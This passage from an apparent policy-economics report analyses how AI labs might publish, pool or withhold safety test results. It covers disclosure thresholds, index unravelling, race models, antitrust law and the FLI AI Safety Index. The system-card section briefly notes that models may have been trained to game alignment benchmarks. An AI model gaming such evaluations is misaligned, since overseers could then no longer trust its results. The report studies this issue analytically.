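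Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, described earlier, predicts that labs will withhold almost nothing, because readers will come to assume that a silent lab has the lowest possible score. The argument requires that publishing is free and that readers know every lab has a score. If either condition fails, some labs can gain by withholding their scores.

### Why a lab may stay silent

Publishing a safety result takes staff time and legal review, and the details may help competitors. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager decides whether to release information about a firm's value. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides on the model, explains that because disclosure has a cost, the manager releases information above a certain threshold and withholds the rest.

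Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points. If every lab below 20 stays silent, readers estimate a silent lab's score at 10, the average for that group. A lab at 20 then ends up with 10 whether it publishes (20 minus 10) or stays silent. Labs above 20 do better by publishing, and labs below 20 do better by staying silent. Readers can still infer that a silent lab scored below 20, but they can't tell whether it scored 19 or 2.

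The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no lab gains by publishing. Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) gives the general version of Verrecchia's result, that the threshold rises with a fixed cost. The threshold falls when reputation is worth more. If a point of reputation were worth 2 instead of 1, only labs below 10 would stay silent at a cost of 10.

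Richarson also describes Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. The main model of noisy tests, without score inflation, gives the same result. If publishing costs 5, a lab publishes 61% of the time when the noise variance is 100 and 80% when it is 25. But labs that can inflate their scores respond to a less noisy test by inflating them more.

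Labs may also stay silent even when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. As Onuchic and Ramos describe it, his explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of having taken the test, and an untested lab can't prove that it is untested. Labs that scored below about 41 then hide their scores. Readers know that a silent lab may be untested, with an expected score of 50, or may have scored below 41. Weighing the two possibilities, they estimate its score at about 41, so a lab that scored lower gains by staying silent. If 90% of labs have taken the test, a silent lab is more likely to be hiding a low score, and only labs that scored below 24 hide their scores.

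A publisher can remove doubt about which labs took part by listing those it has tested, even if it prints none of their scores. The doubt remains if the publisher lets labs drop out unannounced. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave the labs in its pooled report that option.

### Whether one lab's openness encourages another's

According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), whether labs publish more when their rivals do depends on which choice burdens them, publishing or staying silent.

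In their model, readers want to know whether a single claim is true. If the senders are labs, the claim might be that a training method they all use produces safe models. Each sender may receive evidence about the claim, and chance affects each sender's evidence independently. A sender with evidence can show it or pretend to have none. All senders choose at the same time, and each wants readers' belief in the claim to be either as high or as low as possible, depending on its interests.

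The net cost of showing evidence is positive if legal work or lost secrets matter most, and negative if hiding evidence costs more, for example because it could lead to a fine. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

Each lab publishes its evidence if the evidence is favourable enough. If messages are free, the threshold for publishing is the same however many other labs there are. At the threshold, a lab's own belief equals the belief that readers form when it stays silent. Suppose both are 40%. Another lab's evidence may move readers up or down, but because the first lab shares their belief, it expects them to end up at 40% on average whether or not it publishes, just as it would if it were the only lab.

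When publishing harms a lab, the lab and its readers disagree about how safe its method is if it stays silent, and other labs' evidence then matters. Suppose publishing harms lab A as much as a 20-percentage-point drop in readers' belief that its method is safe. At the point where A is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, it privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the method is safe, while readers who see it stay silent put the chance at 40%. Publishing would raise readers' estimate by 20 points, which exactly offsets the harm.

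Now suppose lab B publishes the result of a test that gives the right answer four times in five. If A has stayed silent, a good result moves readers from 40% to 73%, and a bad one moves them to 14%. Given its own evidence, A puts the chance of a good result at 56%, so it expects readers to end up at 47% on average. Publishing would now gain A only 13 points, less than the 20 needed to justify it, so A stays silent. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, by the same three economists, describes this effect, which lets A leave part of the persuading to B.

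The example reverses if the 20-point penalty falls on silence instead of publishing. At its threshold, A privately puts the chance at 40%, while readers who see it stay silent put it at 60%. A's 20-point gain from their mistake equals the penalty, so A is indifferent between silence and publishing. With B's test, A expects readers to end up at 53%. Silence is then worth only 33% to A after the penalty, so A publishes, which is worth 40%.

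Both effects are stronger when B reveals more. One lab's openness therefore discourages another's if publishing is burdensome, and encourages it if concealment is burdensome. The discouraging effect resembles free-riding, but it occurs even when A and B want readers to believe opposite things, because A still expects B's evidence to correct some of the readers' error.

The effect of a lab's concern for its reputation also depends on whether disclosure or concealment is costly. Kartik and colleagues note that when disclosure is costly, a single sender with more to gain from persuasion discloses more, because the cost matters less by comparison. When concealment is costly, the sender discloses less for the same reason. A fine large enough to make a small lab publish might not be enough for a lab with billions in revenue at stake.

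### How an extra lab can leave readers worse off

If senders bear a cost for concealing evidence, readers always gain from an extra sender, because they get its evidence and the other senders also disclose more. If senders instead bear a cost for disclosing evidence, an extra sender leads the others to disclose less, and readers may lose more from this than they gain from the extra sender's evidence.

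Kartik and colleagues give an example in which a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each sender has an 80% chance of having evidence. That evidence puts the probability that the claim is true at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and showing it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36. The reader picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth (0 for false, 1 for true). With no evidence, the reader's expected loss is 0.25.

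A lone sender who wants the reader's belief to be high shows evidence of 0.7 or 1, which reduces the reader's expected loss to 0.1864. When a second sender wants the belief to be low, each sender shows only its most favourable piece of evidence, and the expected loss rises to 0.19. The increase is small, but it goes against the expectation, which courts rely on, that opposing sides bring out more of the truth.

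The difference comes from senders with evidence of 0.7. A lone sender shows this evidence because doing so raises the reader's belief by about 0.39 compared with silence, which is just worth the cost. If a second sender may also speak, the first expects to gain slightly less than 0.36, so it stays silent.

Raising the disclosure cost to 0.38 can make this reader better off again. There is then an equilibrium in which one sender never discloses because the cost is too high, so the other behaves as if it were alone and the expected loss returns to 0.1864. A regulator that slightly lowers the cost of publication could therefore sometimes end up with less information.

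These two senders have opposed interests, while labs usually all want to look safe. But Kartik and colleagues report that, with other numbers, adding a second sender still leaves readers worse off when both senders want them to hold the same belief. Readers might also know less than before if a government ran a weak safety test of its own and labs responded by publishing less.

These results assume that labs' payoffs rise linearly with readers' belief, so they may fail if labs only care about reaching a pass mark. They also assume that chance variation in each lab's evidence is independent of the other labs'. In an appendix, Kartik and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, where all informed senders have the same evidence and messages are free.

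The equivalent here would be two companies that sell the same model, each with a 50% chance of having seen the model's only test result. Readers can treat them as one company with a 75% chance of having seen it. Silence from both companies is more suspicious than silence from one, so each publishes more. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 100, the publishing threshold falls from 41 to 33. If the companies' interests were opposed, each would publish less than it would alone, because readers couldn't tell which one was hiding something.

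### When each lab has its own level of safety

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* covers the case where all the evidence concerns one shared fact, but each lab has its own level of safety. If those levels are unrelated, readers learn nothing about lab A from lab B's score. Lab A then makes the same decision about publishing as it would if lab B didn't exist, whatever the disclosure costs are.

The in-between cases follow from the main model of noisy tests. Suppose publishing costs 5, B always publishes, and neither lab can inflate its score. With the usual variances of 100, the share of the time that A publishes depends on the correlation between the labs' safety:

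| Correlation ρ | How often A publishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 17% |

These figures come from the model and are not published findings. The effect is modest at ρ = 0.5 but very strong when the labs are equally safe, the case closest to the model of a single shared fact. In that case, readers of B's score already know a good deal about A, so A gains much less by publishing its own.

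When the publisher names the labs, correlation gives the labs that publish less reason to inflate their scores, but if publishing is burdensome, it also gives them less reason to publish. A regulator could keep the first effect and avoid the second by requiring every lab to publish, or by making silence worse for a lab than publishing.

### Who would join an index

A safe lab has a much stronger reason to take part if results are published by name than if they are pooled in an index. Suppose readers estimate lab A's safety score at 55, but A could prove that it is 75. Publishing under its own name would raise their estimate by 20 points. If A instead joined an index whose nine other members averaged 55, readers would see only the new average of 57 and raise their estimate of A by 2 points. If taking part were worth the effort only for a gain of more than 5 points, A would publish its own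 score but wouldn't join the index.

This assumes that readers think no worse of labs outside the index. If readers suspect that those labs have something to hide, a lab gains more by joining, but an unsafe lab gains almost as much as a safe one. A lab that scores 35 would lower the index from 55 to 53, but readers would still judge it at 53. An index may therefore attract the labs that wouldn't want to publish their own scores.

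### How an index breaks up

Even if every lab joins, the safest ones may want to leave. Suppose four labs score 80, 75, 72 and 53, and the publisher prints only the average, 70. Readers know which labs are in the index and estimate each lab's score at 70. Each lab also has a signed copy of its own score, which it can show to anyone.

The lab that scored 80 looks 10 points better if it publishes its own score than if readers see only the four-lab average of 70. Readers can then subtract 80 from the total of 280 and work out that the other three labs average 66.7. This gives the lab that scored 75 a reason to leave the pool, and its departure gives the lab that scored 72 a reason to leave too.

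| Lab that names itself | What readers think if it stays | What it gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 75 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 72 | 62.5 | 9.5 |

If labs lose nothing by naming themselves, all three leave the pooled index, and readers learn the last lab's score of 53 by subtraction, even though that lab never agreed to publish anything. The result is the same as under ordinary unravelling, except that readers can calculate the last score instead of inferring it from the lab's silence.

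Labs can be kept from leaving the index if they lose something by naming themselves. If that loss is 11 points, even the best lab would be worse off leaving, so every lab stays. If it is 9 points, the lab at 80 leaves, but the lab at 75 stays because the 8.3 points it would gain are less than the loss. Readers then estimate the three remaining labs' scores at 66.7 each. They can also work out that none of the three scored above 75.7, because a lab with a higher score would have left.

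If the cost is below 8.3, the whole index collapses, because once the lab at 75 leaves, the lab at 72 has even more to gain by leaving. A small fall in the cost, from 8.5 to 8, therefore raises the number of departures from one to three.

Most of the labs that leave would have preferred the index to survive. If naming itself costs a lab 8, the lab at 80 ends up with 72, slightly more than the 70 it had in the index. But the lab at 75 ends up with 67 and the lab at 72 with 64, so both would have been better off if nobody had left. They leave because earlier departures have already lowered the average. The four estimates add up to 280 whether or not labs leave, so the labs as a group lose the 24 that three of them spend on naming themselves.

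This assumes that labs leave one at a time and look only at their immediate gain. At a cost of 9, there is a second equilibrium in which three labs leave. If the lab at 75 expects the one at 72 to leave, staying would put it in a pool with only the lab at 53, at an average of 64, so it would gain 11 by leaving. The lab at 72 would gain 9.5 if it expected the one at 75 to leave. Both gains exceed the cost, so a rumour that others are about to leave could break up an index that would otherwise hold.

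One lab's openness therefore encourages another's here, even though publishing is costly. Kartik and colleagues find the opposite. In their model, B's evidence helps A when A's silence makes readers too pessimistic about the fact that A and B both have evidence about. In the index, each lab that leaves takes a good score out of the average that the remaining labs depend on. Readers know the total exactly, so when they raise their estimate of one lab, they must lower their estimate of the others.

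Pressure from customers could also break up the index. Suppose revealing its score costs a lab 11, but some customers start to avoid labs that don't, which costs each of those labs 3. The net cost of leaving the index falls to 8, and three labs leave. The lab that scored 53 stays, so it loses 3 for not showing its score, and readers now know the score anyway.

A publisher that wants to keep the index pooled could require members to sign a contract that penalizes them for revealing their scores. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the best score and the average, which is 10 in this example, minus whatever a lab already loses by revealing its score. If the publisher doesn't know how large the gap will be, it has to set a high penalty, and the labs that expect to do best are the most likely to refuse such a contract.

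The tester could also refuse to give labs signed copies of their scores. All four labs could then claim to have scored 80, and readers would know only that some of them were lying. This would stop working once the best lab paid another trusted tester to score it.

### How outsiders can recover single results

An index can also reveal single scores when no lab chooses to leave. If a publisher prints two averages of the same two labs with different weights, readers can solve for both scores. Suppose lab A scores 70 and lab B scores 50. An average with equal weights is 60. An average weighted by users, with three quarters of the weight on A, is 65. Then

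A + B = 2 × 60 = 120

3A + B = 4 × 65 = 260

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2A = 140, so A is at 70 and B at 50. With more labs, readers need as many differently weighted averages as there are labs. If a publisher reports three indexes of the same three labs, one weighted equally, one by users and one by revenue, readers can work out each lab's score when the user and revenue figures are public, unless one set of weights is a combination of the other two.

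Readers can still estimate each lab's score from rounded averages. If the publisher rounds both averages to whole numbers, readers can place A within 1.5 points of 70 and B within 2.5 points of 50. Rounding to the nearest 5 points widens these margins to 7.5 and 12.5 points, which would protect the labs better but also hide small changes in the industry's safety.

Changes in membership can reveal a lab's score, just as changes in weights can. If a fifth lab joins the four-lab index and the average falls from 70 to 68, the total has risen from 280 to 340, so the new lab scored 60. If instead a lab quietly leaves the four-lab index and the average falls to 66.7, readers who know which lab left can work out that it scored 80. Both calculations assume that the other labs' scores haven't changed.

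A publisher can make it harder to work out a new member's score by retesting every lab whenever the membership changes, because readers then can't tell how much of the index's movement is due to the newcomer. It could also keep the number of members secret, but that would make the index harder to interpret. Even with these precautions, each lab in a two-lab index can work out the other's score by subtracting its own from the total.

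### When publication needs the labs' consent

Labs could also agree to decide as a group whether to publish individual scores. In Onuchic and Ramos's model of such decisions, each member of a team recommends publishing or hiding the team's result, and a fixed rule turns the recommendations into a decision. The rule might let any member publish alone, follow a single leader or require everyone to agree. Readers know the rule but don't see who recommended what.

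If every member can publish alone, the team's results become public, as in ordinary unravelling. If at least one member can't publish alone, there is also an equilibrium in which the team hides some results.

Suppose labs A and B each score 30, 50 or 70, with all nine combinations equally likely, and a table of both scores is published only if both labs agree. If readers expect a lab to refuse only when it scores 30, they will take a missing table to mean that at least one lab scored 30. Each lab averages 42 across the five combinations that fit, so readers will estimate each lab's score at 42. A lab that scored 50 or 70 would rather publish than be estimated at 42, and a lab that scored 30 would rather not publish, so the labs act as readers expect.

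The labs publish in only four of the nine cases. If A scores 70 and B scores 30, readers estimate both scores at 42, and A can't change that. Unravelling fails because readers can't tell which lab refused. If the labs' scores always moved together, readers could infer both from a refusal, and Onuchic and Ramos show that all results would again be published.

Now suppose A alone decides, and hides the table only when its own score is 30. Readers who see no table conclude that A scored 30, but they estimate B's score at 50 because A's decision gives them no information about it. In equilibria where the team hides something, readers assume the worst about any member who could have decided alone to publish, but they may still think better of the others. Onuchic and Ramos call this blame, and find that giving a member more power over publication increases that member's share of the blame.

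An equilibrium with full disclosure also exists under every rule. If readers assume the worst about every member of a silent team, no member gains by hiding anything. But this belief is hard to justify when everyone must agree to publish, because one member can hide a result that is good for all the others. Onuchic and Ramos propose a test for whether readers' beliefs fit the team's rule, and full disclosure passes it only when publishing takes less agreement than hiding.

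Consent works differently if the publisher has already printed the average. Onuchic and Ramos assume that every combination of members' results is possible, but a known average rules most of them out, so what follows is a derivation and not their result. In the earlier four-lab example, suppose the publisher will print the individual scores only if all four labs agree, and the lab at 53 refuses. Readers learn nothing from the refusal, because unless all four scores are equal, at least one lab is below the average and has a reason to refuse. Readers therefore still estimate every lab's score at 70, and the individual scores are never published.

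If a majority is enough, the three labs above 70 vote to publish separate scores, and the lab at 53 loses 17 points. The consent rule can therefore matter more than the cost of publication. But requiring unanimous consent keeps the index pooled only if labs are also barred from publishing their own scores. Otherwise, the lab at 80 can publish its score without the others' consent.

The rule for who can publish a team's result also affects how hard members work. When a team hides a bad result, readers divide the blame as if every member did the expected work, so a member who secretly did less may get more or less blame than it deserves. Onuchic and Ramos find that if work mainly benefits the member who does it, letting every member publish alone gives the strongest incentive to work. If it mainly benefits the other members, requiring everyone's agreement gives a stronger incentive than letting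 members publish alone.

This suggests that a rule of unanimous consent would weaken a lab's incentive to make its own model safer but could strengthen its incentive to do research that mostly helps other labs. The comparison fits best when the labs decide together whether to release a table of scores. It fits less well when the publisher always prints an average, because readers then see a bad collective result whether or not the labs agree to release the details.

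## What rival labs learn from each form of publication

When a pooled index is the simple average of two labs' scores, each lab can work out the other's score because it knows its own. If the index is 60 and lab A scored 70, lab A can double the index and subtract 70 to get lab B's score of 50. Outsiders can't work out either score without more data, such as a second average with different weights.

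The more labs an index pools, the less a lab can learn by subtracting its own score. In the earlier index, which pooled scores of 80, 75, 72 and 53, the lab at 80 learns only that the other three average 66.7. If it shares its score with the lab at 75 and gets that lab's score in return, the two can work out that the remaining labs average 62.5. Any three labs that share their scores can work out the fourth's.

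The main model shows how much this matters. The table gives A's slope for each kind of reader, assuming that ρ is 0.5 and that each rival knows its own safety exactly. (These figures, and those below for what A gains from a rival's opinion, are derived from the model and are not published findings.)

| Reader | Two labs, named | Two labs, pooled | Four labs, named | Four labs, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
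| The public | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| A rival lab | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Pooling two labs makes no difference to what a rival learns. Pooling four cuts the rival's slope by more than half.

### Impressing a rival or alarming it

So far, A has cared about what the public thinks of it, and perhaps of its rival, B. A may also care what B believes. A might want B to think A is far ahead, so that B gives up on a contract or a line of research. Or A might want B to overestimate a danger, so that B stops to deal with it while A carries on.

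Let v be the value to A of a one-point rise in B's estimate of A's safety, and r the rival's slope from the table. A's inflation becomes

x = (ws + vr)/k

If v is 0.5, two named labs each inflate their results by 6.8 points instead of 4.7, and two pooled labs each inflate theirs by 5.1 instead of 3. Pooling still reduces inflation by 1.7 points, but that is a smaller share of the total. With four labs, each inflates by 6.3 points when named and 2.7 when pooled, so pooling weakens both motives.

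When A wants to alarm B, v is negative, because a bad result for A suggests that B's similar model may be unsafe too. A then wants to show the public a good result and B a bad one. At v = −0.5, two labs inflate their results by 2.5 points if named and 0.9 if pooled. Below −0.7, a lab in a two-lab index would make its result look worse than it is. A lab that can also write to its rivals privately avoids this conflict by sending them the alarming evidence and showing the public the rest.

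### Warnings that rivals don't trust

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses such private exchanges. In the model, two competing labs each have an early warning system for AI risks. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

The first of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated safety work.

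An example (not the paper's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 10 and would save it 100 if the danger is real. With no rival, the lab would start the project if it put the chance of danger above 10%. Now suppose there are two labs, and if only one stops to do the project, it loses another 20 and its rival gains 20. Each lab would then do the project only if it put the chance above 30%, whatever it expected the other to do. At 25%, neither does the project, even though both would be better off if both did.

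The second result is that selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Suppose B initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. A's system gives a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 20% where it isn't. If A reports honestly, a warning raises B's estimate to 50%, and B starts the project. But suppose A also searches its results and finds something alarming to show B in half the cases where the system gave no warning. B knows that A does this, so a warning now raises B's estimate only to 27%. B therefore ignores A's warnings, including the genuine ones.

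According to the model, warnings are most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. A published score doesn't let them do that, whether or not it names the lab. With a named score, rivals at least know which lab's evidence they need to check, while a bad figure in a ten-lab index could come from any of the ten.

A real accident would be much harder to dismiss as manipulation, but it might not slow the labs either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which second place is worth almost nothing. It predicts that a limited disaster won't have a decisive effect unless it changes the players' payoffs, for instance by leading regulators to impose liability. The disaster could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is more likely to turn out well than its rival's. Named safety results might help, because two labs that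 see scores of 70 and 50 can't easily both believe they are the safer one. If the labs saw only the earlier four-lab index of 70, the lab at 53 would know it was below average, but each of the other three could still believe it was the safest.

### Knowing where rivals stand in a race

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) support a weaker claim than its abstract makes. The abstract states that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and their own, the greater the danger, which seems to favour secrecy.

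In one model of an AI race, each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so cutting corners helps a team win. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

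If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If they know everyone's, the leader's safety depends on its lead. The leader has to cut safety just far enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by cutting further to overtake it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if e is 1, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance is 40%.

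The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but no publication rule can keep a team from knowing its own. Publication can only tell teams about their rivals. This raises the risk in two rows, makes no difference in one, and lowers it in the row where e is 0.5 and µ is 1. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

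In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. A lead matters more when the race's decisiveness, m, is higher. A half-point lead gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 10. They find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut safety when they learn that they are close, and the first effect is stronger in less decisive races.

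Both theoretical models are about information on capability, not safety. A safety result can still reveal capability, for example when it shows that an AI model could help build a weapon. If two labs published only the average of such results, each lab could work out what the other's model can do from the average and its own result, while the public couldn't tell which lab's model was the dangerous one.

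Labs might also use published results to check whether rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that observability and coordination over time don't arise in a static race, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does address observability. In its model, firms can see a rival's internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes breaking a joint slowdown more attractive, because the firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A broad index might have a similar effect. If one of four labs secretly improves by 12 points, an index that averages their scores rises by 3, and the other labs can't tell from it who broke the agreement.

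Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers much fuller openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. In an illustrative model, three racing labs get through AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. Publishing the findings would also slow the labs to this coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Publishing only a table of scores would not, because a lab could see from it that it was behind but not how to catch up.

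### What firms learn through a trade association

*Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) models a similar exchange among ordinary firms. Each firm has its own noisy estimate of future demand. A trade association collects the estimates and returns only an aggregate, such as the average, to the firms that contributed.

Sharing gives each firm a better estimate, but it also hurts each firm because its rivals get the same estimate and they all adjust their output together. Kirby finds that consumers gain in every case, and that firms gain overall if their costs rise steeply enough with output, because mistakes about how much to produce are then expensive. If each extra unit of output lowers the price by b, producing q units costs dq², and the firms' estimates are half signal and half noise, then two firms gain from sharing when d exceeds about 0.37b, and ten firms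 gain when d exceeds 3.2b.

The firms can learn as much about demand from the average as from the full list of estimates, because they all want to know the same fact. This reasoning applies better to labs measuring a danger common to all their models than to labs measuring their own safety, where averaging loses information.

Kirby assumes that firms report honestly, arguing in part that a single firm can't easily distort an aggregate. *The Sugar Institute learns to organize information exchange* offers some historical support for this assumption. It describes an association of US sugar refiners that returned production and delivery data to its members in aggregate between 1928 and 1936. There is no sign that members misreported their figures, though they sometimes withheld them, and the larger firms blocked attempts to exchange sales data. If labs behaved the same way, missing results would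 be a bigger problem for an index than false ones.

*Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare* (Vives, 1990) finds that firms lose their incentive to share information if everyone receives the aggregate, but keep it if only contributors do. A lab can read a public safety index without contributing to it. The publisher could give contributors extra detail, such as a breakdown by type of risk, but this would give rival labs more information than the public gets.

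In Vives's model, sharing information raises the total gain to firms and consumers when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but lowers it when they compete on price. So an exchange that improves everyone's information isn't necessarily good for society.

Some firms see only a market price, which works much like an index. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and a firm that makes 30 units sees a price of 20. It can infer that total output is 80 and that its rivals made 50. This tells the firm a rival's exact output if it has only one rival, but if it has three, it learns only their total. In real markets, changes in demand make even that total uncertain. In another example of signal jamming, a firm that wants its rivals to think its costs are low can push the price down by producing more than it otherwise would.

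Firms can police each other even when only their total sales are published. *Information exchange in cartels* (2020) finds that publishing this total can make nearly perfect collusion possible. A firm that knows the total can calculate its own share. If its sales fall along with everyone else's, demand is probably weak, but if its share falls, a rival may be secretly cutting prices. Labs that had agreed to slow down might likewise use a pooled index to detect that one of them had cheated, but not to identify which one.

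### What competition law allows

Competition authorities are usually more suspicious of firms sharing individual data than aggregates, because individual data make it easier for firms to monitor each other. *Information exchange in cartels* describes guidelines along these lines in the European Union and Japan as of 2020. Japan's authority allowed exchanges that didn't clearly show individual firms' quantities.

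Aggregating data doesn't always protect the companies that share it from a lawsuit. The law firm Venable (2004) describes a US case about oil companies that exchanged salary data. The court let the case go ahead partly because some of the figures combined data from as few as three companies. It also objected that much of the data concerned current and future salaries, that the public couldn't see it and that the companies discussed it at meetings. A private safety index covering only two or three labs would have some of the same features. A public index wouldn't be secret, and safety scores aren't prices or wages.

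US law allows some exchanges of information between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself but weigh most other agreements' benefits to competition against their harms. In a 1978 case quoted in *Information Collection and Dissemination*, the Supreme Court accepted that information exchanges can sometimes make markets more competitive.

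Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to publish its own results should face little legal risk under it. An index that labs set up together reveals less about each lab but involves an agreement.

Agreements about how to act on the results probably carry more legal risk than the results themselves. If labs promise to pause development whenever a model fails a safety threshold, a court could see this as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead calls such pauses a hard case and argues that uncertainty alone can deter labs from cooperating. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, possibly for this reason.

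The uncertainty has grown since December 2024, when the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Felstead suggests restoring them with explicit protection for AI safety research. Congress could also create an exemption like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

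Labs already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how this exchange works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forum's members see each other's individual results or only aggregates.

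## Named and pooled reports in use

Most published AI safety results name the company they describe, though a few reports pool results from several companies. The clearest test of the model would be to publish the same labs' results on the same tests in one form and then switch to the other, but nobody appears to have done this. Current practice still shows which of the model's assumptions hold for AI. Banks, hospitals and nuclear plants have used both forms for longer, and their records show how organisations respond to each.

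### What labs publish about themselves

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a new AI model to describe the tests it ran and the results. System cards report each lab's results separately, but the lab publishes them itself and chooses the tests, which version of the model to test and how much to explain.

Outsiders can check little of what these documents contain. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. She also finds most of the labs' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. In the model's terms, the inflation cost k is probably low, and readers don't know its value.

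Readers also learn less from comparing labs that take different tests. Suppose two labs are equally safe, but B ran an unfamiliar test, so readers treat its result as having a noise variance of 400 instead of 100. A then inflates its own result by 4.4 points instead of 3.3. At ρ = 0.5, the difference is only 0.2 points. (These figures are derived from the model, as are the other calculations about labs in this section.)

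Rival labs also read system cards. According to Cotra, competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But the documents rarely give enough detail for another lab to copy a method and see whether it works.

An outside tester can sometimes publish results without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, marking 12 as partnerships with developers and three as having no company involvement. All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen. A lab can't withhold a result that an outsider can obtain alone, but outsiders need the lab's help to test models it uses only internally.

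### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies by name. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute wants to make safety practices comparable so that companies face reputational pressure, which would raise the stake w in the model.

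The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, including model cards, and from a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, using their own weights for the indicators. The institute published the average of their grades for each named company and kept each expert's grades confidential.

| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
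|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

If the institute had published only the average of the nine scores, readers would have seen 1.27, roughly a D. They wouldn't have known that the top three companies average 2.32 and the other six 0.75.

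Pooling the experts' grades has a different effect from pooling the labs. If each expert's error had a variance of 100 and the errors were independent, averaging seven grades would cut the variance to about 14. Readers would then trust the grade more, so a lab reported separately would have a slope of 0.875 and inflate its grade by almost 9 points instead of 5. The real effect is probably smaller, since the experts all read the same evidence and may make the same mistakes.

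The index grades companies' conduct, not the safety of their models. A company can improve its conduct on paper, for example by publishing a safety framework, which sets out the risks it will test for and how it will respond. The institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its future score with "relatively modest effort". Some of these would be real improvements, but the institute also finds that published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. A company could therefore earn some credit for a document that changes little.

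Information sharing is one of the six graded areas and accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators. A company that publishes little tends to get a lower grade there even if its models are safe. This penalty for concealment makes openness more attractive, whereas a publisher that only printed test results would omit labs that shared none.

The grades don't show that this pressure works. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. They might have done worse without the index, because competition was growing at the same time, but there is no similar group of ungraded labs to compare them with.

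### METR's pooled report

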